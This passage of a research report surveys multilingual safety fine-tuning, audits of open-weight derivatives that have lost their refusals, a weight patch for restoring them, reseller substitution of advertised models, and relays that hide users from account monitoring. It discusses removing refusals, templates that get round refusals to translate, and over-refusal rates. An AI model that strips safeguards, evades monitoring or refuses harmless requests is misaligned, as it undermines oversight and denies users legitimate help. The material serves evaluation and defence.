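Here y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ is the worse one. π is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before DPO began. β sets the strength of the effect, and σ is the logistic function used earlier. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

In an invented example with β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts the probability of the worse answer to a quarter of its starting value. The loss falls to 0.41, which counts as progress, even though the model is now less likely to write the preferred answer. Training can therefore lower the loss without making the model write good Hausa.

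Lemofouet and colleagues say that SFT teaches a model how to refuse, while DPO teaches it when to refuse. The claim about DPO is doubtful, because after DPO the model's scores were almost the same as the original model's. So were several of the printed answers, including a switch to Chinese in reply to the same harmless question. DPO may have undone the SFT, or the SFT may not have carried over properly. In either case, the rate of wrongful refusals could be low only because the model went back to giving confused answers.

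The helpfulness scores are also too generous. Gemini rated two fluent answers helpful although they misidentified a millet dish. No native speakers graded the results. On this evidence, SFT with all 10,000 examples was the best version tested, but it still refused about a quarter of harmless requests and would not be ready for the public.

The experiment also cannot show whether the quality or the quantity of data matters more, because the team never trained on 3,000 uncorrected examples for comparison. A Hindi study in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues offers better evidence, since 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

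### How often published fine-tunes lose safety

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, studied models already published on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. They started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, filtered them by keyword and by how well they were documented, and then picked a varied group by hand. The main test covered models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, of which seven were fine-tunes or edited versions of Llama 3.2 1B and four were of Qwen3 1.7B.

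Eight of the 11 derivatives, six from Llama and two from Qwen, scored lower on safety than the original chat model. Three of the eight lost more than five points on a 100-point scale, while one Qwen derivative gained 18. The researchers report an average loss of 4.9 points for Llama, but they include the raw Llama model from before chat training, which is not a fine-tune of the chat model. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points.

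These figures don't measure how common the problem is across Hugging Face, because the selection favours well-documented models and the researchers deliberately included some that their makers had trained on harmful data or modified to remove refusals. The researchers used standard public benchmarks, none of which tested the models in Indonesian or Hausa.

The scoring was also noisy. Three language models voted on each answer, and their votes were unanimous for only 22% of answers. The safety score may also miss much of what matters, since a Llama derivative with its refusals deliberately removed lost only 1.9 points. The census shows at most that safety often changes after fine-tuning, usually for the worse in this group, and that deployers should test a downloaded model rather than assume it behaves like the original.

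### A patch for models that have already lost refusals

Han and Takahashi also built a patch that needs no training. They calculate a direction from the original chat model, much like the refusal direction, and strengthen it in the derivative's weights:

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

W is a table of weights in one layer, v is the direction scaled to length one, and ΔW is the change to the weights. If λ is 0.2, the part of the layer's output that lies along v grows by 20%, and the rest stays the same. One patch works on every model derived from the same original, and a deployer can remove it.

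The table gives average scores out of 100, where higher is better. The acceptance score is higher when a model refuses fewer harmless requests. The Llama 3.2 averages include the raw model.

| Model family | Safety, original | Safety, derivatives | Safety, patched | Acceptance, derivatives | Acceptance, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
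| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 41.1 | 33.5 |

In all four model families, the patched models were safer on average than the original chat model, but they also refused more harmless requests. This trade-off was worse for the larger models. At 8 billion parameters, the size that many local groups use, safety rose by only 1.3 points, while acceptance of harmless requests fell by 4.4.

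Across all four areas tested, which also included cyber misuse and general ability, the patch recovered about 55% of the losses in the small Llama derivatives and 36% in the small Qwen ones. It recovered 10% in the 8-billion-parameter models and left the 27-billion-parameter ones slightly worse overall. Some individual models also got worse, including three Llama 3.2 derivatives.

Nobody has shown that the patch works in Hausa or Javanese. The English refusal direction carries over poorly to some low-resource languages, so a local group would need to test the patch in its own language. The researchers plan a staged release because someone could use the same technique to weaken refusals.

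### Safety data for many languages at once

A local team that wants to retrain its model first needs examples of harmful requests in its language. Ordinary translation can fail because a well-trained model may refuse to translate them. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoid this with templates:

1. A language model replaces the harmful words in an English request with labelled blanks.
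2. The model translates the remaining text, which is now harmless.
3. It fills the blanks with harmful terms, with harmless ones and, where they fit, with the names of real local groups, places or events.
4. A different model checks the results.

The harmless versions matter as much as the harmful ones, since they teach a model not to refuse a request just because of its wording. The released dataset, MSafeTemp, contains more than a million examples in 44 languages, built from 2,500 English requests. With the wording otherwise unchanged, local names led to unsafe answers about as often as generic terms did. But fewer than half of the underlying requests that failed did so with both, so testing with local names found failures that generic terms missed.

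The team trained several models on this data with SFT, then trained each with DPO on pairs of its own answers. The table shows three chat models before training and after both stages. The first two measures are averages across many languages, and the last is GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

| Model | Harmful-response rate | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |
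| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |

Safety improved in all three, and by almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it included. Mathematical ability fell much more than any ability did in the Indonesian study. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that their general training data partly caused this drop, which a team building a homework app would have to fix before release.

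Llama's low rate of wrongful refusals may not hold on other tests. On OR-Bench, a separate English test, its refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. The researchers judged about a fifth of the OR-Bench requests to be actually harmful, so some of the increase may be appropriate. Their own harmless requests have a similar flaw. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked, but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

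### The value of harmless examples in Singlish

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence on how to avoid wrongful refusals. They worked on Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, and fine-tuned an older SEA-LION regional model built on Llama 3 8B. Before this training, SEA-LION gave toxic answers to 50.5% of unsafe prompts, slightly worse than Llama 3 8B at 47.0%, though both did badly.

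For training data, the team built 25,000 prompts from posts on local forums and Reddit. Half were safe, and GPT-4o wrote refusals for the unsafe half. The team tried Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) alongside SFT and DPO. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. DPO needs a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, so it could use only the unsafe half of the data.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Safe prompts refused |
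|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| SFT then DPO | 8.1% | 24.0% |
| SFT then KTO, all data | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| SFT then KTO, unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 30.6% |

KTO did well only when its data included safe prompts. Without them, it caused even more wrongful refusals than DPO, so its good results came from the safe prompts rather than the method. SFT alone achieved nearly all of the improvement, so a small team could reasonably stop there. Scores on general English tests fell by about 3% on average.

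Toxicity fell from 50.5% to 8.7% in the study by Lim and colleagues, a reduction of about 83%. They describe it as a 99% reduction, and the review by Lemofouet and colleagues repeats that figure. The best model did refuse 99.6% of the unsafe prompts, but a classifier still labelled some of its answers toxic.

### What a small team would need

The remedies differ more in the data and people they need than in computing power. The table lists what each team used, or what a new team would need to reuse its work.

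| Remedy | Data | Skills | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-up after fine-tuning (Guo and colleagues) | 10 to 50 safety examples | Basic fine-tuning | One H200 GPU for a 7B or 8B model |
| Indonesian safety training (Azmi and colleagues) | 2,014 questions with safe answers | Native-speaking editors, LoRA | One pass through the data |
| Hausa SFT (Lemofouet and colleagues) | 10,000 examples, 3,000 corrected by hand | Hausa editors, LoRA | Two A100 GPUs with 80 GB each |
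| Patch (Han and Takahashi) | None if a patch exists for the base; otherwise about 6,000 prompts | Loading and testing an adapter | One to two minutes on a V100 GPU for a 1–2B model |
| Templates (Neuwinger and colleagues) | The released dataset, if it covers the language | SFT and DPO; someone to check the text | Enough to train a 7B or 8B model twice |
| Singlish SFT (Lim and colleagues) | 25,000 prompts, half of them safe | Local labelling, LoRA | Enough for LoRA on an 8B model |

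If the template dataset does not cover a language, the team would have to generate its own examples. Neuwinger and colleagues wrote the text with a 31-billion-parameter model and checked it with a 120-billion-parameter one, so doing the same would cost far more than downloading the finished data.

The Indonesian and Singlish teams both used GPT-4o to write safe answers. A group that wants to do the same should first check OpenAI's restrictions on using its models' output to train other models. It should also check any refusals it copies. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes a study in which training on another model's unfiltered refusals raised the jailbreak success rate by up to 16.6 percentage points, because some of the refusals were ambiguous.

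For a team with one or two GPUs and a few native speakers, the most practical starting point is LoRA with a few thousand examples, as in the Indonesian study, plus a similar number of harmless requests, as in the Singlish one. If the base model can hardly write the language, as with Qwen in Hausa, the team should look for a better one before spending its budget on refusal training.

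## An audit of what unauthorised resellers actually serve

Unlike a group that fine-tunes an open-weight model, a customer of a shadow API can't be sure which model they are using, because the reseller may serve a different one from the one it advertises. Zhang and colleagues, of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, bought access from three of these services in late 2025 and compared their answers with those from the official APIs.

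### How the team found 17 services

The search began with papers from two 2024 conferences, ICLR for machine learning and ACL for language technology. Among 2,113 accepted papers with public code, the team found 92 projects that used a language model through an API. In 21 of them (23%), the code named an official model but sent requests to a shadow API's address. The team then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses. Those projects led to more addresses, and the team repeated the search until it found nothing new.

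This identified 17 services and 187 papers, of which 116 had passed peer review. The method finds services that researchers use and mention in public code, so it provides little evidence about resellers that supply consumer apps.

Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services. Of the other two, one had registered with the Chinese authorities as an internet content provider, and one appeared in a business register. Eleven of the 17 ran on open-source software for pooling and reselling model access, mostly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI. Four had shut down by the paper's latest version.

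The team tested three services in depth, labelled A, E and H. All three were popular, open to the public and sold models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families. Individuals run A and E, while H is a registered company. E draws on more than 54 suppliers and labels some of its offers as distilled, degraded or reverse-engineered. The team bought only offers that E labelled as official, so customers who choose cheaper ones may get worse results than the team did.

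The audit tested eight models at each of three resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints. It did not test the other 14 services, so its results don't show how they behave.

### Accuracy on medical and legal questions

Through Google's own API, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models that the three resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 37%. On a test of legal reasoning, they scored 40 to 43 points below the official version.

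One MedQA question was about a patient in labour with heavy bleeding. The official model chose the right answer in all three runs, while the resold versions chose the same wrong answer in all nine of theirs.

Gemini 2.5 Flash accounts for most of the drop in scores. Zhang and colleagues report average losses of 15 to 17 points across the medical and legal tests, which also covered GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-Chat. Without Gemini 2.5 Flash, their published counts give average losses of about 3.2 points at A, 1.3 at E and 0.3 at H.

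Results on harder reasoning tasks varied more between resellers. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, reseller A scored 40 points below the official API with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 39 points below with DeepSeek-Reasoner. Across the mathematics and science tests, reseller E lost only 2.6 points on average. A customer who tried a few easy questions could therefore miss a large drop in ability.

### Harmfulness scores in both directions

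The team also sent 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 50 from AdvBench, using four published jailbreak methods. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer on whether it was both usable and harmful. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

| Model and test set | Official API | Resellers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, JailbreakBench | 0.02 | 0.04 at A |
| GPT-5-mini, AdvBench | 0.01 | 0.05 at A |
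| Gemini 2.5 Flash, JailbreakBench | 0.90 | about 0.67 to 0.68 at all three |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AdvBench | 0.95 | about 0.82 at all three |

The two GPT-5-mini rows use one jailbreak method and the two Gemini rows another. The phrase "nearly twice the official value" in the paper's summary refers to a rise in score from 0.02 to 0.04, which over 100 requests is equivalent to about two more fully harmful answers. The fivefold rise on AdvBench also amounts to about two more, because that set has only 50 requests. Neither result shows that A's customers faced a much greater danger.

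The drops for Gemini are far larger. These lower scores make the official model look safer than it is to anyone who studies it through a reseller. A researcher who tested this jailbreak through one of the resellers would report it as about a quarter less effective than it is against Google's own API. A company that relied on the researcher's paper could release a product with too little protection.

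The lower harmfulness score may not mean that the resold model refused more often. An answer has to be useful as well as harmful to score highly, so a less capable model can score low by answering badly, and this same model failed most of the medical questions.

### Identifying a model from its answers

Differences in accuracy and harmfulness show that a reseller's service does not match the official one, but not why. The team looked for the cause with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that works from text alone:

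1. The tester sends a fixed set of questions to several known models through their official APIs.
2. A trained neural network turns each model's answers into a list of numbers, its fingerprint. The team's library held fingerprints for 60 models.
3. The tester sends the same questions to the reseller and makes a fingerprint from its answers.
4. The software measures the distance between this fingerprint and each one in the library, and reports the closest model.

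The distance between two fingerprints a and b is

D = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …]

In an invented example with two numbers per fingerprint, the reseller's fingerprint is (5, 1), the advertised model's is (1, 4) and a cheaper model's is (5, 2). The reseller's fingerprint is at a distance of 5 from the advertised model's and 1 from the cheaper model's, so the tool reports the cheaper model as the match.

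The table shows the closest match for each endpoint. "Weak" marks a correct match whose distance was more than 1.25 times that of the official API.

| Model sold | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | correct | Qwen2.5 7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4 9B | GLM-4 9B | correct |
| GPT-5-mini | correct, weak | correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | correct |
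| Gemini 2.5 Flash | correct, weak | correct | correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | correct | correct | correct |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | correct, weak | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched the wrong model: five at A, two at E and four at H. Some matches fit a profitable swap, such as a small open-weight model sold as GPT-4o-mini. Four others were to a newer or more expensive model than the one the customer ordered. A reseller usually has little to gain from that, so the tool may have confused closely related models. Reseller A may be an exception, because it charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, enough to cover the cost of the newer model.

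The GPT-5 matches are also doubtful. LLMmap matched the models A and E sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4 9B, a small open-weight model, but they scored only 2 to 8 points below official GPT-5 on AIME. The similarly small Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.33% when the team ran it on the same test. The fingerprints were also much further from GLM-4 (about 21 and 24) than official GPT-5 was from its own library entry (13). LLMmap always returns the closest model in its library, even if the real one is missing, so A and E may have served another capable model, or GPT-5 with changed settings.

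### Model Equality Testing

The team's second method tests only whether the reseller's answers and the official ones come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) developed it in *Model Equality Testing* to check companies that host open-weight models.

The tester collects many answers to the same prompts from both services. Software compares answers in pairs and counts the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates

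difference = similarity within official answers + similarity within reseller answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

In an invented example, two official answers agree at 30 positions on average, and so do two reseller answers. If an official answer and a reseller answer agree at 22 on average, the difference is 30 + 30 − 2 × 22 = 16. If both services used the same model, the difference should be close to zero.

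To test whether a difference of 16 is too large to be chance, the software pools all the answers, then many times over splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the difference. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a difference of at least 16, the tester concludes that the services differ.

Gao and colleagues detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials, using about ten answers per prompt. The alterations included watermarking and quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. The test also flagged 11 of 31 Llama endpoints run by established hosting companies in 2024, so a failed test does not prove fraud.

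Zhang and colleagues ran 66 comparisons across four sets of questions. The test detected a difference in 40: 19 of 22 at A, 14 at H and 7 at E. It detected none between resold and official Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME, even though the resold model did badly in medicine and law.

LLMmap also identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers. The team suggests that the resellers served the real model but reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. That could explain the poor medical results, but it would probably have changed the AIME answers too. Performance fell by nearly the same amount at all three resellers, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier or setting, but the audit could not identify it.

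### Could honest resellers have produced these results?

To measure how often the two methods make mistakes, the team built six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute.

| Method | Honest endpoint flagged | Substitute missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

If all 24 resold endpoints were honest, a 3% false-alarm rate would produce about 0.7 failures on average. The team observed 11, far more than chance would explain at that rate.

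But the rate comes from only three honest endpoints, and another team measured a much higher one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMmap wrongly flagged five of the 16 models tested. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce 7.5 failures on average, and 11 or more about one time in ten. When the team added the kinds of instructions and settings that ordinary products use, LLMmap flagged 19 of 30 honest endpoints, and Model Equality Testing flagged 29 of 30.

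Fang's team built a competing test and had to adapt LLMmap for the comparison, so its figures may not apply exactly to the CISPA set-up. CISPA's version identified all eight official models correctly, but the count of 11 is still weak evidence of how common substitution is. Cases are more convincing when several kinds of evidence agree. DeepSeek-Reasoner at A matched a model without the reasoning step, failed Model Equality Testing on mathematics and science, and lost 39 points on AIME. GPT-4o-mini at H matched Qwen2.5 7B, failed the same two comparisons and did much worse on AIME.

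If H really served Qwen, the swap could matter most outside English. Ifebi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused almost no harmful requests in Swahili, while Marx and Dunaiski found that GPT-4o-mini rarely gave harmful answers to single requests in that language. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first study counted refusals and the second counted harmful answers. The CISPA team used English test sets, so nobody has measured the swap's effect in other languages at H.

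Even a correct identification would not show that a reseller meant to deceive anyone. Zhang and colleagues use "deceptive model claim" for any mismatch between the advertised model name and the fingerprint, whatever the seller's intent. A reseller may buy from another reseller and not know which model it is passing on.

### Later audits of other resellers

Fang and colleagues designed their test, KBF, to tolerate ordinary changes in settings. It consists of questions about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of a little-known chemical. The official model answers each question several times, and the team keeps only the questions it answers consistently. A wrong answer is as useful as a right one if the model keeps repeating it, since other models are unlikely to make the same mistake.

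The tester then puts the questions to the reseller and counts the answers that differ. Even the official model sometimes contradicts itself, so the test allows for an error rate p₀, set at the upper end of what the official model's own record supports. If k of the reseller's n answers differ, the test calculates

p = P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

This is the chance that an honest service with error rate p₀ would produce at least k differences. The test flags the reseller if that chance is below 5%.

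In trials with 16 models, KBF detected all 155 swaps to a model of the same or a lower price tier and flagged none of the 16 honest endpoints. It also made no mistakes in the trials with added instructions and settings that had caused errors in the other two methods. In a broader set of 80 honest trials, it raised two false alarms, both for one small, unstable model.

The team then audited six reseller platforms and found that 7 of 28 combinations of platform and model were inconsistent with the official version, though two of the seven were close to the threshold. In the clearest case, Claude Opus 4.6 on one platform gave a different answer from the official model on 47.9% of the questions, compared with 4.3% when the official model was checked against itself.

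Five more platforms brought the total to 12 failures out of 42. Ten of the 12 were Claude models, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 passed everywhere. This makes economic sense because resellers save the most by replacing expensive models. In the CISPA audit, however, DeepSeek models often failed. The two audits used different tests and mostly different models, at different times, so the fall from 46% to 29% does not show that resellers have become more honest.

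Wu, Zhao and colleagues (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, all with English websites and payment by card or PayPal. They flagged nine for answers that differed from the official ones. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag, so a reseller that passes once may fail two weeks later.

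Wu and colleagues also found problems that a check of the model's identity would miss. Four resellers returned requests to use software tools even though the customer had switched tools off. For the same message, five reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that customers pay for) than the official API did. The extra tokens could be hidden instructions, which might change how the model handles harmful requests, or just an inflated count. At one of these resellers, account records showed that the customer paid for the extra tokens.

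#### Does a higher price buy the real model?

Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy, and conclude that price is not even a weak guide to it. Their sample of 24 endpoints at three resellers is too small to support that conclusion, because only a strong link would have shown up.

The other two audits suggest that very low prices are a warning sign. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten resellers that undercut the official price, but only two of ten that matched or exceeded it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Fang and colleagues compared cheap and upgraded versions of the same model on the same seven platforms. They flagged the cheap version of Claude Opus 4.6 on five platforms and the upgraded version on one. Paying more seems to lower the risk, but both audits also flagged some of the more expensive services.

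### What a buyer can check

Some of the proposed remedies depend on companies that have little reason to help. As it writes, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. APIs report these as logarithms, called **log probabilities**, and they reveal much more about a model than its finished text does. Fang and colleagues note that resellers rarely pass them on and that developers of closed models share only a few of the highest ones.

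**Trusted hardware** gives a stronger guarantee. A protected part of the processor runs the model and signs a statement of which software and weights it loaded. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider this the most robust protection against software-level substitution. Customers cannot add it themselves, because the company running the model must install the system and give them a way to verify the weights. For a closed model, that company is the developer, which forbids the resale.

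**Disclosure of provenance** takes almost no effort. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish the endpoint's address, the advertised model version, the date and the price tier, and to keep the raw answers. They also want conferences to treat an undisclosed reseller as a threat to reproducibility. Disclosure helps readers judge a paper, but it does not show the buyer which model is answering.

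That leaves tests that compare a reseller's text with the official model's. All three below are cheap:

| Test | What it compares | Cost of one check | Effect of changed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Longer written answers | Under $1 for Llama models in 2024 | Flagged 29 of 30 honest endpoints |
| KBF | Obscure facts | Up to $0.67, after preparing the questions | Flagged 0 of 30 honest endpoints |
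| Distributional fingerprinting | Simple choices, such as picking a number | $0.003 to $0.048 | Flags some honest endpoints, depending on the model |

The last test, from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), repeats five simple multiple-choice questions for a total of 250 requests and compares how often each service picks each option. The low price applies only if the tester already has the official model's results. For KBF, preparing the questions for six leading models cost $7.07 in total, and the tester can reuse them until the official model changes.

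A weekly KBF check of GPT-6 Astra would cost about $35 a year, which a student or a small app maker could probably afford. Getting access to the official API is harder, and every one of these tests needs official answers for comparison. People often turn to a shadow API because the developer blocks their region or will not take their payment. A colleague in a supported country could collect the official answers and share them privately. Publishing them would be risky, because a reseller could recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

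Mixing models also makes substitution harder to catch. With two rounds of questions, KBF reached a 95% detection rate only when the reseller diverted at least a certain share of requests, which ranged from 15% to 55% depending on the pair of models. A reseller that diverted 5% of requests would often pass. Some resellers now display verification badges, and independent testing sites have appeared, but Wu and colleagues found no published error rates for the sites they reviewed.

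For a buyer with little money, the practical choice is to run KBF regularly with privately shared official answers and stop using any service that fails twice. A buyer without official answers can run an open-weight model on their own machine, so they know which model they are using. They then have to test and repair the model's refusals, which for small models in languages such as Swahili or Yoruba can take more work than checking a reseller.

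## Account monitoring and the resale of Claude and ChatGPT access in China

Account monitoring depends on knowing who is using a model, and a developer can't be sure of that when access is sold through a relay. The problem is most visible in China, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models but thousands of relays sell access to them. A relay's customers also can't be sure which model is answering them.

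### What a developer can infer from an account

Developers monitor accounts to find patterns across a customer's requests. Forty increasingly specific questions about a poison in one week are more worrying than a single question, which could come from a novelist. The developer can connect the forty questions only because they came from the same account.

Qian (2026), of the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues in the newsletter ChinaTalk that account monitoring works only if the developer can link behaviour to an identifiable person and closing an account ends that person's access. Relays weaken both conditions. The developer sees the relay's account and internet address, while only the relay's operator can see which customer sent which message.

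Suppose one person sends ten alarming requests in a month. The invented figures below show what the developer sees if that person has their own account and what it sees if they share one with 49 others.

| | Own account | Shared account |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the month | 200 | 10,000 |
| Alarming requests | 10 | 10 |
| Alarming share | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a user picked at random sent them | 100% | 2% |
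| People a ban would cut off | 1 | 50 |

A rule that flags accounts with more than 1% alarming requests would catch the first account but miss the second. A stricter rule could catch both but would also flag many harmless accounts. Qian reports that the market can replace a blocked relay within hours, so a ban might not have a lasting effect.

An ordinary app also serves many users through one account, but its maker can act against a single user when the model's developer asks. A relay makes its money by hiding its customers from the model's developer.

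Qian also writes that the relay operator, not the developer, controls how the model runs for these customers, but this is true only when the relay substitutes another model. If the relay forwards messages unchanged, the developer still controls how the model runs and loses only the ability to link messages to a person.

### Who sells access, and why people buy it

About six of the roughly 30 tenants in one office building in Beijing's Haidian district sell Chinese customers access to Claude and other US models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* (October 2026). An Gwang-seop (안광섭, 2026), in a ZDNet Korea column on China's token grey market, cites the same report for an estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of sellers nationwide. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent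 blockage* (2026) repeats only the upper end of that range.

Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describe sellers advertising openly on GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app Telegram, and taking payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Separate businesses supply the relay operators with accounts, and smaller resellers buy access from the operators wholesale. Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain, so when a developer shuts down one operator, the suppliers and customers remain.

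The buyers include professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and companies that build the models into their own products. Many want Claude for coding. Anthropic does not sell to customers in China, and since September 2025 it has also excluded businesses elsewhere that are majority-owned by companies based in unsupported regions. Registering directly requires a foreign phone number and credit card, while a relay accepts the payment apps people in China already use.

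Qian reports that relays usually charge about one yuan, or roughly 14 US cents, for usage that officially costs a dollar. Some of the discount comes from sharing flat-rate subscriptions among several people, and some from accounts bought with stolen cards, though Qian could not establish how much. Other relays save money by serving a cheaper model or earn more by selling their customers' conversations.

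*Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the price of a million output tokens at $7.50 for Claude Opus 4.8 on the most reputable relays and $4.20 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. At those prices, Chinese model developers have to compete with heavily discounted American models.

#### Is the trade illegal?

Dagher and colleagues call the resale illegal and argue that the US government already has the tools to pursue the sellers. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) attributes the ban on Chinese users to the US government, whereas Anthropic describes it as its own policy, adopted for national security reasons. The difference matters because a seller that breaks a company's terms can lose its accounts, but to prosecute, the government would have to show that the seller had also broken a law, such as one on fraud or export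 controls.

The sellers' location also limits what US courts can do. But IANS reports that some sellers have set up companies in the United States and other countries to sign contracts. US courts have jurisdiction over the US companies.

Payments are another lead. Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 relays and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. Tracing cryptocurrency would not work on the other 60. Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it linked to China rose after US companies released new models, but it could not confirm why.

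### Were there 10,867 relays or 80,000?

In September 2026, the security company Team Cymru published a count of relay servers, and news reports gave very different totals. Both totals are correct, because the company confirmed 10,867 relays during eight days of scanning and later raised its count to more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). The detailed findings come from the first group, so they may not describe the other 70,000 or so.

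Nearly all of the first 10,867 ran one of two related open-source programs. They were spread over 457 hosting networks, and none hosted more than about 11% of them, so pressuring any one hosting company would have little effect.

Server counts do not measure the number of sellers. One seller can run hundreds of servers, and Qian found that some programmers run a private relay to keep their data away from commercial relays. The rise from 10,867 to 80,000 may also partly reflect a longer search rather than a growing market.

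Team Cymru looked more closely at 304 relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, or about 13 per relay. Several people can share an address. These addresses sent about 14 terabytes of data to the relays and received more than seven.

Seventeen relays connected directly to Anthropic's API and sent 58 times as much data as they received. Team Cymru said this could indicate large-scale automated use. But coding tools often resend long files and earlier messages with each request, so ordinary programming could produce a similar imbalance. The researchers could not see the prompts or answers, so they could not confirm what the traffic was for.

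Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, reports that Team Cymru examined a sample of 100 servers. Some appeared to serve people avoiding regional bans, and others appeared to be part of attempts to copy a model's abilities. The headline's "malicious activity" is therefore too strong a description of the whole network.

### How Anthropic detected large campaigns

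Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It has many legitimate uses. For example, the US think tank CNAS (2026) notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic forbids other companies from distilling Claude to build competing models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

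That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. The campaigns stood out when Anthropic compared accounts. Many sent near-identical requests aimed at the same narrow skills, and some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and timing. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace some accounts to individual researchers.

Monitoring can therefore work through a relay when someone sends enough similar traffic. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to spot but did not hide it completely. Someone who asks a single dangerous question leaves no pattern to detect. Account monitoring is not wholly absent on this route, as the report's opening table predicted, but it gives the developer little information about individual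 users.

Detecting a campaign also did not stop it immediately. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so it must still have had working accounts.

The February post does not include the underlying data, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. In September, a joint advisory by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), supported the main claim and named the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. China's commerce ministry replied that companies worldwide, including American ones, use distillation.

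A second Anthropic report, dated 10 September, attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to a summary by An Gwang-seop, who discloses working as a sales partner for MiniMax in South Korea. That is over nine times the total reported in February for all three companies. Anthropic may have detected more of this traffic or there may have been more of it, but the bans and detection tools announced in February had not stopped it.

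### What 1.45 million bans show

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. This shows that the company closes accounts on a large scale. It does not show what share of misuse the company finds, which would be

detection rate = rule-breaking accounts banned / all rule-breaking accounts

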